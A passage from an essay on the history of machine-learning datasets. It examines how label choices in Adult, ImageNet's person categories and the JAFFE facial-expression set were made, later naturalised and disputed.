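P(*f(x)* = 1 | *y* = 1, *A* = *a*) = P(*f(x)* = 1 | *y* = 1, *A* = *b*)

Accuracy, the size of both violations, and the apparent value of three well-known methods for making models fairer all changed substantially with the threshold. Near $25,000, a method had to sacrifice much more accuracy to satisfy either criterion than it did near $50,000. With one of the methods, enforcing demographic parity made equal opportunity steadily worse as the threshold rose. At high thresholds, so few people counted as high earners that the results for equal opportunity became too uncertain to compare. A researcher who used only Adult could therefore have concluded that making a model fairer sacrifices little accuracy, when that result depended partly on the $50,000 threshold.

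Ding and colleagues offered new datasets from a larger and more recent survey. For the income task, they kept the $50,000 cutoff so that researchers could replace the old data with the new, and they also supplied other cutoffs. But the same cutoff now defines a different task. In the 2018 data, which cover a somewhat different selection of people, about 37 per cent have incomes above it.

Some later researchers have changed the label. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025) uses the reconstructed data with the median as its default threshold. But *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) still uses the $50,000 label, and it describes Adult and four other datasets as "well-established" and in no need of further cleaning for fairness research. *FCx* (2026) describes the tasks in Adult and its sister dataset almost identically, as predicting whether a person's income exceeds 50K.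 Yet UCI's *Census-Income Database* warns that the sister dataset's label is based on total income and Adult's on adjusted gross income, so the two may behave differently. The last two papers are good examples of naturalisation, although researchers also have a practical motive to leave the label alone, as the crockery team had with its tea vessels.

### Fourteen kinds of terrain, or five

Högberg and colleagues describe a similar effect in the work of Barrett and colleagues, who trained a model to classify the surface of Mars from images, to help choose a landing site for a rover. The model was 74 per cent accurate with 14 types of terrain. Barrett and colleagues then sorted the same pixels into five broader classes and trained a new model, which was 92 per cent accurate.

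The 18-point gain does not by itself show that the second model is better, because merging classes can raise a score without any change to the model. Suppose Barrett's team had kept the first model and merged its answers, using a rule *g* that assigns each of the 14 classes to one of the five. Whenever *f(x)* = *y*, *g(f(x))* = *g(y)* also holds, so every correct answer stays correct. If the model confused two types of terrain that *g* puts together, that error disappears. Merging can therefore raise the score, as with Huang's pasture and stubble, but can never lower it. The accuracy of blind guessing also rises, from one in 14 to one in five if the classes are equally common.

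Which model is better for the mission depends on which confusions matter. A model doesn't need to distinguish two kinds of sand that a rover can cross equally well. But if the rover would get stuck in one of them, a model that labels both "sand" is useless for that mission, however high its score.

### From choice to subjectivity

The full title of Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff's paper calls every ground truth "a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth". They sort ground truths by how people make them: by direct measurement, expert interpretation, crowd consensus, or synthetic methods (simulations and generated data). In each case they find choices that another team could have made differently. They want researchers to document those choices, state where a dataset is reliable, and compare the results of building several ground truths for the same problem.

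They answer four objections. The first is that a ground truth is the best available representation of natural facts, and they reply that other choices would have produced a different one. The second treats experts as oracles or neutral sensors, but medical experts disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier readings. The third is that more data would solve the problem, and they argue that someone has to choose that data too. The fourth is that documentation takes work, which they concede, but they think the work is necessary.

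The last two replies are sound. The first doesn't prove enough, because two representations can differ and both be accurate, as a road map and a geological map of the same county can. When two radiologists disagree about a tumour, their disagreement is evidence that at least one of them is wrong or that the image is inconclusive, not that the patient's condition depends on who is looking.

A label can depend on people's choices and still be factually right or wrong. Högberg and colleagues miss this when they write that ground-truthing is "creative, interpretative, contingent, and therefore subjective". Someone measuring a lake's temperature has to choose a thermometer, a depth and an hour, and the reading can still be half a degree too low. Similarly, somebody chose the $50,000 income threshold in the Adult dataset, but each person either had earned more than that or had not, and a label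 that got this wrong would be wrong whatever anyone thought.

Their own best examples rely on this. A catalogue of fresh craters on Mars counted a crater as fresh only if there were images from before and after the impact, and Högberg and colleagues remark that it probably labelled some "genuinely fresh" craters as not fresh. They also ask whether the makers of a mushroom dataset introduced errors by putting every species of unknown edibility into the poisonous class. The makers can only have done so if those mushrooms are edible or poisonous regardless of their labels. The same goes for TESLA, where Westcott's objection is worrying because the laboratory tests may have given the wrong answer about what happens in a patient.

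Critics who call a label subjective may mean only that human judgement went into the dataset. But human judgement goes into every measurement, so it can't be a reason to trust one less than another. In a stronger sense, a label is subjective if the right answer depends on whom you ask. Saliency comes close, though even there it is a matter of fact where most viewers look first. "Employee fit" may be more subjective still. So the critic has to examine each label scheme and ask whether the question it is meant to answer is useful and whether the recorded answers are correct. One can criticise Adult's threshold on the first count and perhaps the mushroom labels on the second.

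Jaton makes a similar slip in a short essay for Issues in Science and Technology, *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, where he calls ground-truth datasets "limited and arbitrary". His own recordings show researchers giving reasons for one choice after another. For example, rectangles were cheaper, and famous faces would have caused problems for the program. The choices were contingent but hardly arbitrary. The position paper's advice to compare several ground truths for one problem doesn't depend on the stronger claim. Ding and colleagues made such a comparison without having to deny that incomes are facts.

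### Being there

In most of this research, sociologists watched people at work or interviewed them soon afterwards, so it is not genealogy in the strict sense. Their methods give them evidence that historians rarely get. Jaton was present on 12 December 2013 when the researchers discussed asking annotators for outlines and settled on rectangles, and he has the discussion on tape. Someone who found the researchers' files 20 years later would see the rectangles but might never learn that they had considered outlines.

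Observation has limits too. Observers can work only where they are given access, and Jaton helped to select the photographs, so he was describing work he had taken part in. Interviews depend on memory, and some of the TESLA participants spoke to him after they had learned of the doubts. Above all, naturalisation takes time. Jaton could watch a ground truth being made, but he had to go back to the papers from 2007 and 2008 to explain why the reviewers in 2014 expected results on pictures of single objects.

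Nobody kept notes on the decisions behind the Adult dataset as it was being made. Ding and colleagues could identify the source survey by matching columns, but matching can't explain why someone chose $50,000 as the threshold. We rely mainly on Kohavi's account of the dataset's purpose, given almost 30 years later.

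## How is the history of a dataset written, and what did ImageNet's show?

ImageNet's makers left far more records of their work than Adult's did, including papers and lecture slides that a historian can use to find out how they made the dataset. ImageNet is a collection of some 14 million labelled photographs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her team first presented in 2009. A group of researchers, most of them at Google, used it to try out a plan for writing genealogies of machine learning data.

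### A plan for historians of data

Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) set out a plan for writing the history of datasets in *Bringing the People Back In*. They said that critics of unfair programs had studied problems with what datasets contain, such as too few pictures of people outside the West, but had paid much less attention to who made the datasets and why. They also wanted more than transparency, since seeing inside a system is little use to people who can't change it.

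They treat datasets as infrastructure, meaning tools that other work depends on and that users, unlike maintainers, rarely notice while they function. A dataset's categories limit what a model can learn. Some datasets become benchmarks, which are shared datasets with a scoring rule, and researchers treat higher scores on them as progress. Datasets also stand in for messier problems, much as fruit flies stand in for other animals in genetics, and engineers carry methods developed on public datasets into commercial products.

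To study something people have stopped noticing, Denton and colleagues borrow a method called infrastructural inversion from the information scholar Geoffrey Bowker, who had written about naturalisation with Susan Leigh Star. The historian puts the background in the foreground. Most engineers ask which model scores highest on a dataset, whereas a historian using this method asks who chose the dataset's categories and who did the labelling. Denton and colleagues pose four questions, and each calls for different evidence:

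- How do the makers of datasets describe and justify their decisions? Researchers can answer this from published papers and documentation, read closely across many datasets.
- How did particular benchmarks come about? This takes a detailed history of a few influential datasets, including interviews with their creators and with other people who worked on them.
- How does a benchmark become authoritative? The evidence here is patterns of citation, ties between institutions and the habits of researchers.
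- How do people collect and label data today? This requires fieldwork in laboratories, because much of the negotiation leaves no written trace.

Jaton's two years in a photography laboratory were fieldwork of the last kind. Ding and colleagues were working on the second question when they tracked down the survey behind the Adult dataset. Denton and colleagues also wanted researchers to shift their attention from the people in the data to the people who collect it.

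### Making ImageNet

ImageNet's label scheme came from WordNet, a database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began in 1985. WordNet groups words into sets of synonyms and arranges the nouns in a tree, so that a husky is a kind of working dog, which is a kind of dog, and so on up through broader categories such as mammal. One of the linguists, Christiane Fellbaum, told Li about an abandoned side project to find a picture for every concept in the tree, and Li decided to find hundreds for each.

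In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) aimed to illustrate most of WordNet's 80,000 or so noun entries with 500 to 1,000 photographs each. A program sent the synonyms in each entry to several image search engines, then tried longer phrases such as "whippet dog" and translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. It collected more than 10,000 candidate images per category on average, most of them wrong. Li (2010) reports in her talk slides, *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, that 80 per cent of the candidates for "bottlenose dolphin" were right but only 4 per cent of those for "walrus".

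People therefore had to check the pictures, and Li's slides estimate how long that would take:

40,000 categories × 10,000 photographs × 3 checkers ÷ 2 photographs per second = 600,000,000 seconds

Checking the images would take one person 19 years of nonstop work. According to *Where have we been?*, a talk by Fei-Fei and Deng (2017) (Li publishes as L. Fei-Fei), the team first considered using undergraduates. They then considered having a program do part of the work, but decided that a machine-labelled dataset could never be better than the best programs of the day. They chose Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where about 49,000 workers in 167 countries did the checking. The collection grew from nothing in July 2008 to three million images that December.

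Each worker saw a category's definition, a link to Wikipedia and a page of photographs, and clicked on the photographs that matched the definition. In effect, workers answered a yes-or-no question about a word that someone else had chosen. A worker who thought another word suited a picture better could not record it as the label.

Workers disagreed more often about narrow categories than broad ones, so the team adjusted the number of votes to the category. At least ten people voted on each image in a sample, and the team used these votes to calculate how likely an image was to be correct after any combination of answers. With two yes votes and no dissent, a "cat" image was 97 per cent likely to be correct, but a "Burmese cat" image only 83 per cent. Workers then voted on each remaining image until its probability passed a fixed threshold. If the threshold were 95 per cent, two yes votes would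 be enough for a cat, but three would not be enough for a Burmese cat. Deng and colleagues mention no other standard for a correct image, so the percentages presumably measure how well a few votes predict the verdict of a larger group.

A separate group of people then checked a sample of images from the mammal and vehicle branches and found that 99.7 per cent were right. The 2009 version had ten other branches, including birds, tools and fruit, but none for people. By 2014, ImageNet had 21,841 categories, thousands of them for people. That year Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, some of whom had made the dataset, wrote in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that this check had been "done on the entire ImageNet", though their next sentence mentions only mammals and vehicles. This looks like naturalisation on a small scale.

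The 2014 paper is mainly about a yearly contest that used 1,000 of the categories. The researchers checked 1,500 of the contest's test images themselves and found five errors, which again gives an accuracy of 99.7 per cent. That figure is better evidence for the contest data, which is what most researchers mean by "ImageNet". Only three of the 1,000 categories were for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

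### Fifteen texts

Several of the same researchers then applied their plan to ImageNet in *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* (Denton, Hanna, Amironesei and colleagues, 2021), published in *Big Data & Society*. They analysed 15 texts. Ten were by or about ImageNet's creators, including papers, slides, recorded talks and a news story, and the other five were later works by other people. Their method was critical discourse analysis, which means reading texts for the assumptions and power relations behind their wording. They did no interviews for the article and used nothing written by the annotators, because hardly any such texts survive. They therefore had good evidence of how the creators justified ImageNet in public, but less of how the team reached its decisions.

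The article's first theme is the accumulation of data. In the early 2000s Li worked on programs that learn from a handful of pictures, because pictures were scarce. In 2012 a team from Toronto won the ImageNet contest with a model that had 60 million adjustable numbers, far too many to set with the older, smaller datasets. By 2017 researchers at Google and Carnegie Mellon University were training on 300 million images, and other fields had built MusicNet and ShapeNet in imitation of ImageNet. The article calls the belief behind this growth an "ideological formation", in which people accumulate data as an end in itself. The texts do show how quickly researchers changed their minds, but researchers had a reason to want more data, because their programs did better with it. Li and Deng quote the 2017 work as finding that performance kept rising with each tenfold increase in data.

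The article calls its second theme the computational construction of meaning. On this reading, ImageNet's creators assumed that the visible world is already divided into concepts that anyone can recognise at a glance. The evidence includes their references to "verifying" labels and to the "accuracy" of search results, which imply that each picture has a right answer. In a 2012 talk, Li described a student who summed up a picture after seeing it for a fraction of a second, and she got a laugh by saying that the student was "not special". The 19-year estimate also fits this reading, since it allows half a second per photograph.

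However, other evidence shows that ImageNet's creators knew people did not all see the same thing. Deng and colleagues illustrated their voting rule with six people who disagreed about Burmese cats. They also reported that for some categories no image won a majority, and concluded that such a category "cannot be easily illustrated by images". Li's slides describe a quiz to make sure workers had read the definition, and a way for them to report categories that nobody could picture. The creators attributed the disagreement to careless workers or difficult categories. That explanation is reasonable for a breed of cat, where a worker can be factually wrong, but much less so for a word like "snob". The article would have been more convincing if it had separated the two cases instead of objecting to a theory of vision in general.

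The third theme is hidden labour. ImageNet's creators called Mechanical Turk a "godsend" but did not disclose what they paid the workers. On one slide, Li asks, "So are we exploiting chained prisoners?", and on the next few she answers with survey figures on the incomes of Mechanical Turk workers in general. The article argues that the creators treated the workers as interchangeable and did not acknowledge them as individual contributors. This is largely fair, although the 2017 talk ends with a list of contributors, friends and advisers that names 34 people, followed by "49k Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers".

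### Losers and snobs

By then ImageNet was already notorious for its pictures of people. The researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen had gone through its "person" branch category by category, and in September 2019 Crawford and Paglen published the results in *Excavating AI*. A child in sunglasses was labelled "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person". A pregnant woman asleep on an aeroplane was a "snob", and a young woman lying on a beach towel was a "kleptomaniac". Other categories sorted people by race, nationality or morals, and some were slurs. Crawford and Paglen traced the categories to WordNet and called their method an archaeology of datasets. (They examined several others, including JAFFE, a set of photographs of Japanese women's facial expressions.)

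Crawford and Paglen also trained a model on the person categories alone and put it online as *ImageNet Roulette*, where anyone could upload a photograph and see how the model labelled them. The Art Newspaper (2019) reproduced a post by a user who got only words for Black people, whatever picture he tried, although the possible labels included "doctor" and "parent". The project showed what could happen when these labels were applied to people, but it was not evidence that anyone else had used them that way. Crawford and Paglen themselves say that ImageNet was usually used for object recognition.

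### From 2,832 categories to 158

ImageNet's makers were already revising the person branch before the release of *ImageNet Roulette*. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, a paper whose authors include Li and Deng, say they began the project in autumn 2018. They closed downloads of the full dataset in January 2019 and submitted the paper that August. *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* instead says that the creators removed about half the images of people five days after *ImageNet Roulette* was released. On that day, 17 September, Yang and colleagues posted a summary of their work, saying that they were still preparing the new version. A notice from ImageNet (2021) announced it eighteen months later. Crawford and Paglen themselves report that the images went offline in January. Princeton University's *Researchers devise approach to reduce biases in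 computer vision data sets* credits the art project with drawing more attention to the problem. That attention may have hurried the announcement, but it can't have prompted a project that had begun a year earlier.

The revision had two stages. First, 12 graduate students read the words and definition of every person category, without judging the pictures. They marked a category unsafe if it was inherently offensive, such as a slur, or might offend when misapplied, such as a religion or sexual orientation. They had instructions to exclude anything they were unsure about, and they excluded "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist". Then Mechanical Turk workers rated the remaining categories from 1 to 5 for imageability, meaning how easily the word brings a picture to mind. Yang and colleagues recommended keeping only categories that averaged at least 4.

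| Person categories | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Before the revision | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Marked unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe, but rated below 4 for imageability | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Left | 158 | 133,697 |

The two middle rows add up to 2,674 categories. ImageNet's notice gives the number removed as 2,702, but the old and new versions differ by 2,674, so the notice's figure is probably wrong.

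Imageability was a convenient measure because psychologists had a well-tested procedure for it, but it does not quite fit the purpose. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5, perhaps because raters thought of their own daughters, yet a photograph of a woman on her own cannot single her out as a daughter, since every woman is one. Yang and colleagues point out this mismatch. They also say that calling a category safe means only that the word is inoffensive, and that applying it to someone based on a photograph may still be wrong.

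### Who used the new version?

Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, looked at 65 models in a popular software library, all trained on some form of the full ImageNet. Only one had used the revised version. By their count, only 20 of the 65 were trained after its release, but one in 20 is still very few. Most of the others had used the 2011 version, which was no longer on the official site, or in-house copies at Google and Microsoft. Like the crockery team, these developers may have wanted comparable scores.

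They also found 25,593 images from the deleted categories still in the dataset, because the same picture had often been filed under a second label. Some of these were harmless, such as a "songstress" who was now a "singer", but others had moved from "cover girl" to "G-string". The surviving person categories included "friend" and "stranger", and "sleeper" contained pictures of animals and of people photographed without their knowledge. There was also nudity. The 12 students had judged whether words were offensive, which helps to explain how such pictures got through. Luccioni and Crawford mistakenly write that the students had judged images.

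Their larger objection is to what they call automated essentialism, the idea that one can tell who a person is from a photograph. The argument is strongest for words that describe a relationship, such as "stranger". A person is a stranger only to someone else, and the photograph doesn't show to whom. The argument is weaker for "skier", which may just mean a person on skis. Even a label like that can imply too much, and Yang and colleagues wondered whether "basketball player" should become "person interacting with a basketball".

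### What the history added

Most of what caused the scandal could be found without knowing ImageNet's history. For years, anyone who opened the person branch could have found a child labelled "loser", without knowing anything about WordNet or Mechanical Turk. The same is true of the duplicate categories and the nudity. Yang and colleagues had to pay people to look at a sample of images to learn that, on average, only 6.2 per cent of the images in a person category showed people with dark skin. They did not have to know where the images came from.

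*On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* argues that Crawford and Paglen's archaeology is not enough, because it implies that someone can expose the hidden assumptions, remove the bias and carry on. The criticism is harsh, since Crawford and Paglen say explicitly that deleting offensive terms is not an easy fix. But a history can explain how the labels got into the dataset, and that explanation affects what to do about them.

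According to Yang and colleagues, ImageNet's team checked for slurs in 2009 and removed every category whose WordNet definition contained the word "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or "slur". Some slurs remained because the team mistakenly relied on WordNet's warnings, and its compilers had not marked every offensive word.

The category "Bahamian" is a better example. Its pictures mostly show people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Yang and colleagues explain that search engines return the most distinctive pictures for a word, and that annotators then agree most readily on those. If so, the voting rule that Deng and colleagues introduced to keep out mistakes also favoured stereotypes, and more careful annotators would probably have approved the same pictures. Someone looking only at the pictures might instead blame prejudiced annotators and propose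 hiring different ones.

Mislabelled pictures can even improve a model's score. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on 143 of the person categories, and it was right 55.9 per cent of the time overall but 89 per cent of the time on "ancient", which WordNet defines as a person who lived in ancient times. Many of the pictures in that category showed ancient objects and no person, but the workers had let them through. These pictures were easy to classify because the objects looked so unlike anything in the other categories.

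The records also suggest that ImageNet could have turned out differently. In Li's 2010 slides, the 40,000 categories in the 19-year estimate are marked "subject to: imageability analysis". It is unclear from the slide whether the team had done this analysis or only planned it, but the idea of leaving out words that nobody can picture was available about nine years before Yang and colleagues applied it to categories of people.

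ImageNet included person categories because its makers wanted to illustrate nearly every noun in WordNet's tree. But Fei-Fei and Deng acknowledged in their 2017 slides that relatively few researchers had used the tree, and that most still trained on about a million of the images. So the plan that brought in "snob" and "loser" mattered little to most of the people who used the dataset, which nobody could have learned from the pictures. Nietzsche had this kind of case in mind when he warned against inferring a thing's origin from its present use.

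Much of this causal history comes from ImageNet's own makers, who did not call it genealogy. The 2021 article covers the field's attitudes more than how any particular label arose. The workers are missing from both accounts, although the 2020 plan called for interviews with the people who worked on a dataset. Yang and colleagues suggest that people tend to answer yes when asked whether a thing is in a picture. That may be why several workers agreed that a woman asleep on an aeroplane was a snob, but this is a guess.

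## What happens when such a history gets its facts wrong?

Crawford and Paglen explained their method on a much smaller dataset, JAFFE (Japanese Female Facial Expression), before turning to ImageNet's person categories. JAFFE contains 213 black-and-white photographs of ten women posing expressions such as happiness and fear. Michael Lyons, one of its makers, replied that nearly everything Crawford and Paglen had written about JAFFE was false. Lyons has his own work to defend, but readers can check many of his objections against papers from the 1990s.

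### Ten women and a sheet of plastic

Lyons, then working at a research institute in Kyoto, made the dataset in 1996 with Miyuki Kamachi and Jiro Gyoba, psychologists at Kyushu University. *Coding Facial Expressions with Gabor Wavelets* (Lyons, Akamatsu and colleagues, 1998) describes the procedure. Each woman faced a camera through a semi-reflective plastic sheet that showed her own face, and took the pictures herself. She posed three or four examples each of happiness, sadness, surprise, anger, disgust, fear and a neutral face. This produced 219 pictures, but the makers accidentally left six out of the public version.

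The team then had 92 female students rate pictures from 1 to 5 for each emotion word. Sixty-two of them used all six words, and each rated about half the pictures. The other 30 did a version that left out fear, because fear ratings had varied more than the others in pilot experiments. Gyoba had also warned at the start that Japanese viewers do not reliably recognise posed fear.

The purpose was to test a mathematical model of how the brain codes a face. The model used a grid of 34 points on each face. At each point it measured how strongly the image matched stripes of three widths and six angles, roughly as some cells in the visual cortex do. Two faces with similar measurements counted as similar. On the human side, each picture had six average ratings, and the difference between pictures *a* and *b* was the distance between them:

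√((*a*₁ − *b*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *b*₂)² + … + (*a*₆ − *b*₆)²)

The team ranked pairs of pictures from most to least alike by each method and compared the two orders. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the model averaged 0.57, against 0.37 for a simpler one that used only the positions of the points. (Both averages leave out one woman whose expressions were hard to interpret.)

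The comparison didn't require anyone to decide which emotion a picture really showed. Lyons's team counted that as an advantage, and wrote that using human ratings "relaxes the requirement for ground truth".

### The purpose of the pictures

Crawford and Paglen presented JAFFE as a typical training set. They wrote that it was meant to help machine learning systems recognise emotions in new pictures. They also found "several implicit assertions" in it, including that there are six emotions plus a neutral state, and that a woman's expression has a fixed relationship to what she truly feels.

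Lyons answered twice, first in *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020), which dealt mainly with consent and the dataset's purpose, and then in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (2021), which went through the passage almost line by line.

Lyons's main factual objection is that JAFFE was not made as a training set, and the 1998 paper supports him. For that study, his team did not train a program on the pictures or report any recognition rates. According to Lyons, JAFFE was first used for training after Zhengyou Zhang, a computer vision researcher, heard him give a talk. Crawford and Paglen presumably knew how engineers used JAFFE in 2019 and assumed that its makers had intended that use, the same mistake that Nietzsche accused historians of making about punishment.

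But Lyons goes too far when he calls their claim "pure fiction". In the 1998 abstract, his team wrote that the results showed it was "possible to construct a facial expression classifier". *Dimensional Affect and Expression in Natural and Mediated Interaction* (Lyons, 2007), written twelve years before the dispute, describes the study as "the result of a larger project to build a facial expression categorization system". Lyons also co-authored Zhang's paper, which appeared at the same conference as the first one. So Crawford and Paglen were wrong about the study the pictures were made for, but Lyons's team was interested in classifiers from early on.

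Crawford and Paglen also left out the ratings and described the seven expressions as "organizing buckets" for the pictures. Yet the average ratings are in a text file that comes with JAFFE. According to that file, each label records only what the woman was asked to pose, and the expressions are "never pure expressions of one emotion". The students often saw something other than the label. Only 25 per cent of the fear pictures got their highest rating for fear, while 31 per cent got it for surprise and 28 per cent for disgust.

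The buckets do describe what happened next. In *Comparison Between Geometry-Based and Gabor-Wavelets-Based Facial Expression Recognition*, Zhang, Lyons and colleagues (1998) trained a neural network on the 213 pictures, with the pose labels as the right answers. The network agreed with the labels 90.1 per cent of the time, while the students' highest rating agreed with them 79.5 per cent of the time. But the network had learned from the labels and the students had not, and, as Lyons points out, its makers did not keep the women in the training pictures out of the test pictures. If the network classified a "sadness" picture as happy, that counted as an error, even though Zhang and colleagues thought that some of the women might have posed the wrong expression.

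Lyons also raises two smaller factual objections. The first is that the women were volunteers, not "models". The makers' current web page, KASRL's *The Japanese Female Facial Expression (JAFFE) Dataset*, does call them volunteers, but an apparently older version, KASRL's *The Japanese Female Facial Expression (JAFFE) Database*, has "10 Japanese female models", so Crawford and Paglen may simply have copied the word. The second objection is to a Netflix documentary in which, according to Lyons, Crawford said the research had military origins and funding. The only outside grant that the 1998 paper acknowledges came from a communication centre at the University of Southern California.

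### What does a label assume?

The documents are less useful for judging the "implicit assertions". Lyons replies that his team never claimed there were only six emotions, and he is right that their label scheme doesn't commit them to that claim, just as a team that labels crockery as cups or bowls isn't claiming that no other kinds exist. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist whom Crawford and Paglen cite against such categories, has herself run experiments with five expressions and a neutral face.

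He is less convincing when he says that the work had nothing to do with emotional states. The study did model what viewers saw in posed pictures, so the women posing didn't have to feel the emotions. But the 1998 paper introduces the face as a source of cues to "emotional state", and the warning in the text file describes each expression as a mixture of emotions. Crawford and Paglen could fairly have said that the makers' language shifted from facial expressions to feelings. But they had no evidence that the makers thought the relationship between the two was fixed, or uniform across the ten women.

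Lyons concludes that they built a straw man for rhetorical effect. He infers this from the pattern of errors, but two people who had not read the documentation might have made the same errors in good faith.

### The women in the gallery

Lyons makes a separate complaint about consent. Crawford and Paglen exhibited more than a hundred JAFFE pictures at the Fondazione Prada in Milan from September 2019, and showed the dataset again in Paris in January 2020 at an event for the fashion brand Prada. The women in the pictures had agreed to non-commercial scientific use. The foundation answered that the exhibitions met that condition, which is hard to accept of a show with paid tickets and a catalogue on sale.

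Visitors and press photographers spread the pictures online. Getty Images offered for sale one that clearly showed a woman's face, and Lyons reports that she was "shocked and dismayed" when he told her. Crawford had said that people who found their faces in the exhibition could have them removed, but that helps only those who know they are in it.

This may matter more to the women than anything else in the dispute. It also makes Crawford and Paglen inconsistent, because their essay objects to datasets built from photographs of "unsuspecting people", but that inconsistency has no bearing on whether their history is true. The terms on the makers' record for *The Japanese Female Facial Expression (JAFFE) Dataset* (1997) now explicitly forbid exhibition in galleries.

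### One sentence removed

In 2021, after Lyons's first reply, the essay came out again in a Liverpool Biennial publication and in the journal *AI & Society*. That November the journal published Crawford and Paglen's *Correction to: Excavating AI* (2021). According to the notice, the editor-in-chief had removed one figure because of "copyright and consent concerns", and also removed the sentence about JAFFE's intended purpose. The notice does not call the sentence false. Crawford and Paglen added four clarifications about figures and captions, none of them about JAFFE. The version on their website still has the sentence.

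The notice mentions no change to the list of implicit assertions, although the list loses most of its support without that sentence. A team has to assume that faces reveal emotions if it is building an emotion detector, but not if it is modeling how viewers judge pictures.

### Emotion categories without JAFFE

Crawford and Paglen also claimed more broadly that programs for reading emotions from faces rest on disputed psychology. Readers can check this claim without JAFFE. Researchers have used the six categories since at least Charles Darwin's work in 1872, but the psychologist Paul Ekman did most to establish them. When he entered the field in the 1960s, the dominant view, held by the anthropologist Margaret Mead among others, was that culture shapes expressions. Ekman argued that people everywhere recognise six basic expressions, and that many others vary by culture.

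For Ekman's standard set of photographs, published in 1976, researchers selected the most typical pictures of each expression over several rounds. Liu's team similarly discarded photographs whose salient object was in dispute. JAFFE's makers kept nearly all of their photographs, so their raters had to judge more awkward cases.

Ekman's ideas reached computing by at least two routes. Lyons's team took its six expressions from a 1975 book by Ekman and Wallace Friesen. Ekman and Friesen also published the Facial Action Coding System in 1978, which trained experts use to break facial movements down into component actions. Ekman later helped to automate this system as a co-author of *Classifying Facial Actions* (Donato, Bartlett and colleagues, 1999). A program that automates the system could correctly detect that someone has lowered her brow even if no one knows whether she is angry.

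Research with JAFFE itself gives some reason to doubt that everyone reads faces alike. In a later study by Lyons and others, 82 per cent of Japanese participants classified one woman's anger pose as anger, but only 34 per cent of Americans did. For one disgust pose, the figures were 66 and 18 per cent. Lyons picked these two pictures as illustrations, so the gaps may be larger than usual. Posed pictures also cannot show whether people make these faces when they really are angry or disgusted, which is what the buyer of an emotion detector would want to know.

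Psychologists still disagree about how much of Ekman's theory is right. James Russell and Alan Fridlund have argued with him since the 1980s. Crawford and Paglen quote a 2018 report which says that his theories have failed under scrutiny. The report came from the AI Now Institute, which also published their essay. They also cite a 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues on the "challenges to inferring emotion from human facial movements". Lyons replies that Ekman's work is contested but not discredited. He cites a survey in which most researchers in the field accepted some of Ekman's main views, though Ekman ran the survey himself, with Russell's cooperation. In 2021 *Nature* published "Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide", by Alan Cowen and colleagues, and a commentary on the debate by Barrett.

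"Disputed" is therefore a fair description, and it is enough for the broader claim. Lyons made a similar criticism himself in 2007, when he warned that higher scores on standard datasets would not produce a system "capable of reading human minds", since people judge emotions from context as well as from faces.

### Checking a genealogy

Lyons ends his second reply by saying that critics should read the documentation, ask the makers about anything unclear, and listen if the makers object. Crawford and Paglen could have avoided their worst mistake by reading the documentation.

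Makers are useful witnesses, but they have interests and forget things, so their later accounts need checking too. This applies to Kohavi's recollections of the Adult dataset as well as to Lyons. Documents from the time are better evidence, if they really are from the time. JAFFE's terms now require users to cite *Coding Facial Expressions with Gabor Wavelets (IVC Special Issue)* (Lyons, Kamachi and Gyoba, 2020), a revised version of the 1998 paper. The revision changes the abstract's claim that the results "show that it is possible" to construct a classifier to "indicate that it would be possible". It also adds a remark about the "epistemological difficulties" of using Ekman's standard pictures in another culture.

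The team made the revision openly. They prepared it for a journal issue that never appeared, and the first page has a note that the text is modified. But the 1998 version is the better source for what the makers thought in 1998. The web page has also changed. The older version lists *Automatic classification of single facial images* (Lyons, Budynek and Akamatsu, 1999), which presents a method for classifying faces by sex, "race" and expression. The present version does not list it.

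A reader should also ask whether the historian has separate evidence for a dataset's purpose and its later use. JAFFE would have been a better example for Crawford and Paglen if they had kept the two apart, because the change in how it was used is an unusually well documented case of naturalisation. Its makers supplied graded ratings and a warning about the labels, but many later researchers used it as a benchmark for sorting faces into single categories. By 2007 there were so many such studies that Lyons publicly questioned their value.

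A claim that a category was contingent needs evidence that an alternative was available. In this case one was, since anyone who downloaded the JAFFE pictures also got numerical ratings of them. In 2007 Lyons proposed that benchmarks use such ratings, so that a program would have to predict several numbers for each picture instead of one word. He conceded that this made the learning task more complex and that collecting the ratings on a large scale would be a major project, which may be why single labels remained popular.

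Some datasets have no such records. In 2026 the online repository Kaggle removed a collection of photographs that researchers had used to train programs to detect strokes. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) explains that the collection came with no information about its origin and no confirmed diagnoses, and that it included people with Bell's palsy and celebrities on the red carpet. Anyone who recognises an actor can see that something is wrong with the label, but a historian would have little evidence of who put the picture there, or why.

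## How did scores on shared test data become the measure of progress?

By 2007, when Lyons questioned the value of more studies competing on JAFFE, researchers had been ranking programs by their scores on shared data for about twenty years. Anyone who had entered the field since the late 1980s hardly knew any other way to judge a learning program. Researchers in the 1950s judged programs in other ways and seldom defended one by the percentage of labels it got right.

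### Programs that could surprise their makers

Mendon-Plasek (2023), in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, found that people who tried to build learning machines between 1950 and 1953 prized originality. One of them, the British physicist Donald MacKay, thought that a machine that recognised triangles by comparing each shape with a template would fail on shapes nobody had foreseen. He proposed that the machine instead trace the outline, as a blindfolded person might with a finger, and define a triangle by the sequence of movements. It could then recombine movements it already knew and try out the new sequences as hypotheses. Two such machines might form different concepts from the same data, and MacKay accepted that neither would be objective.

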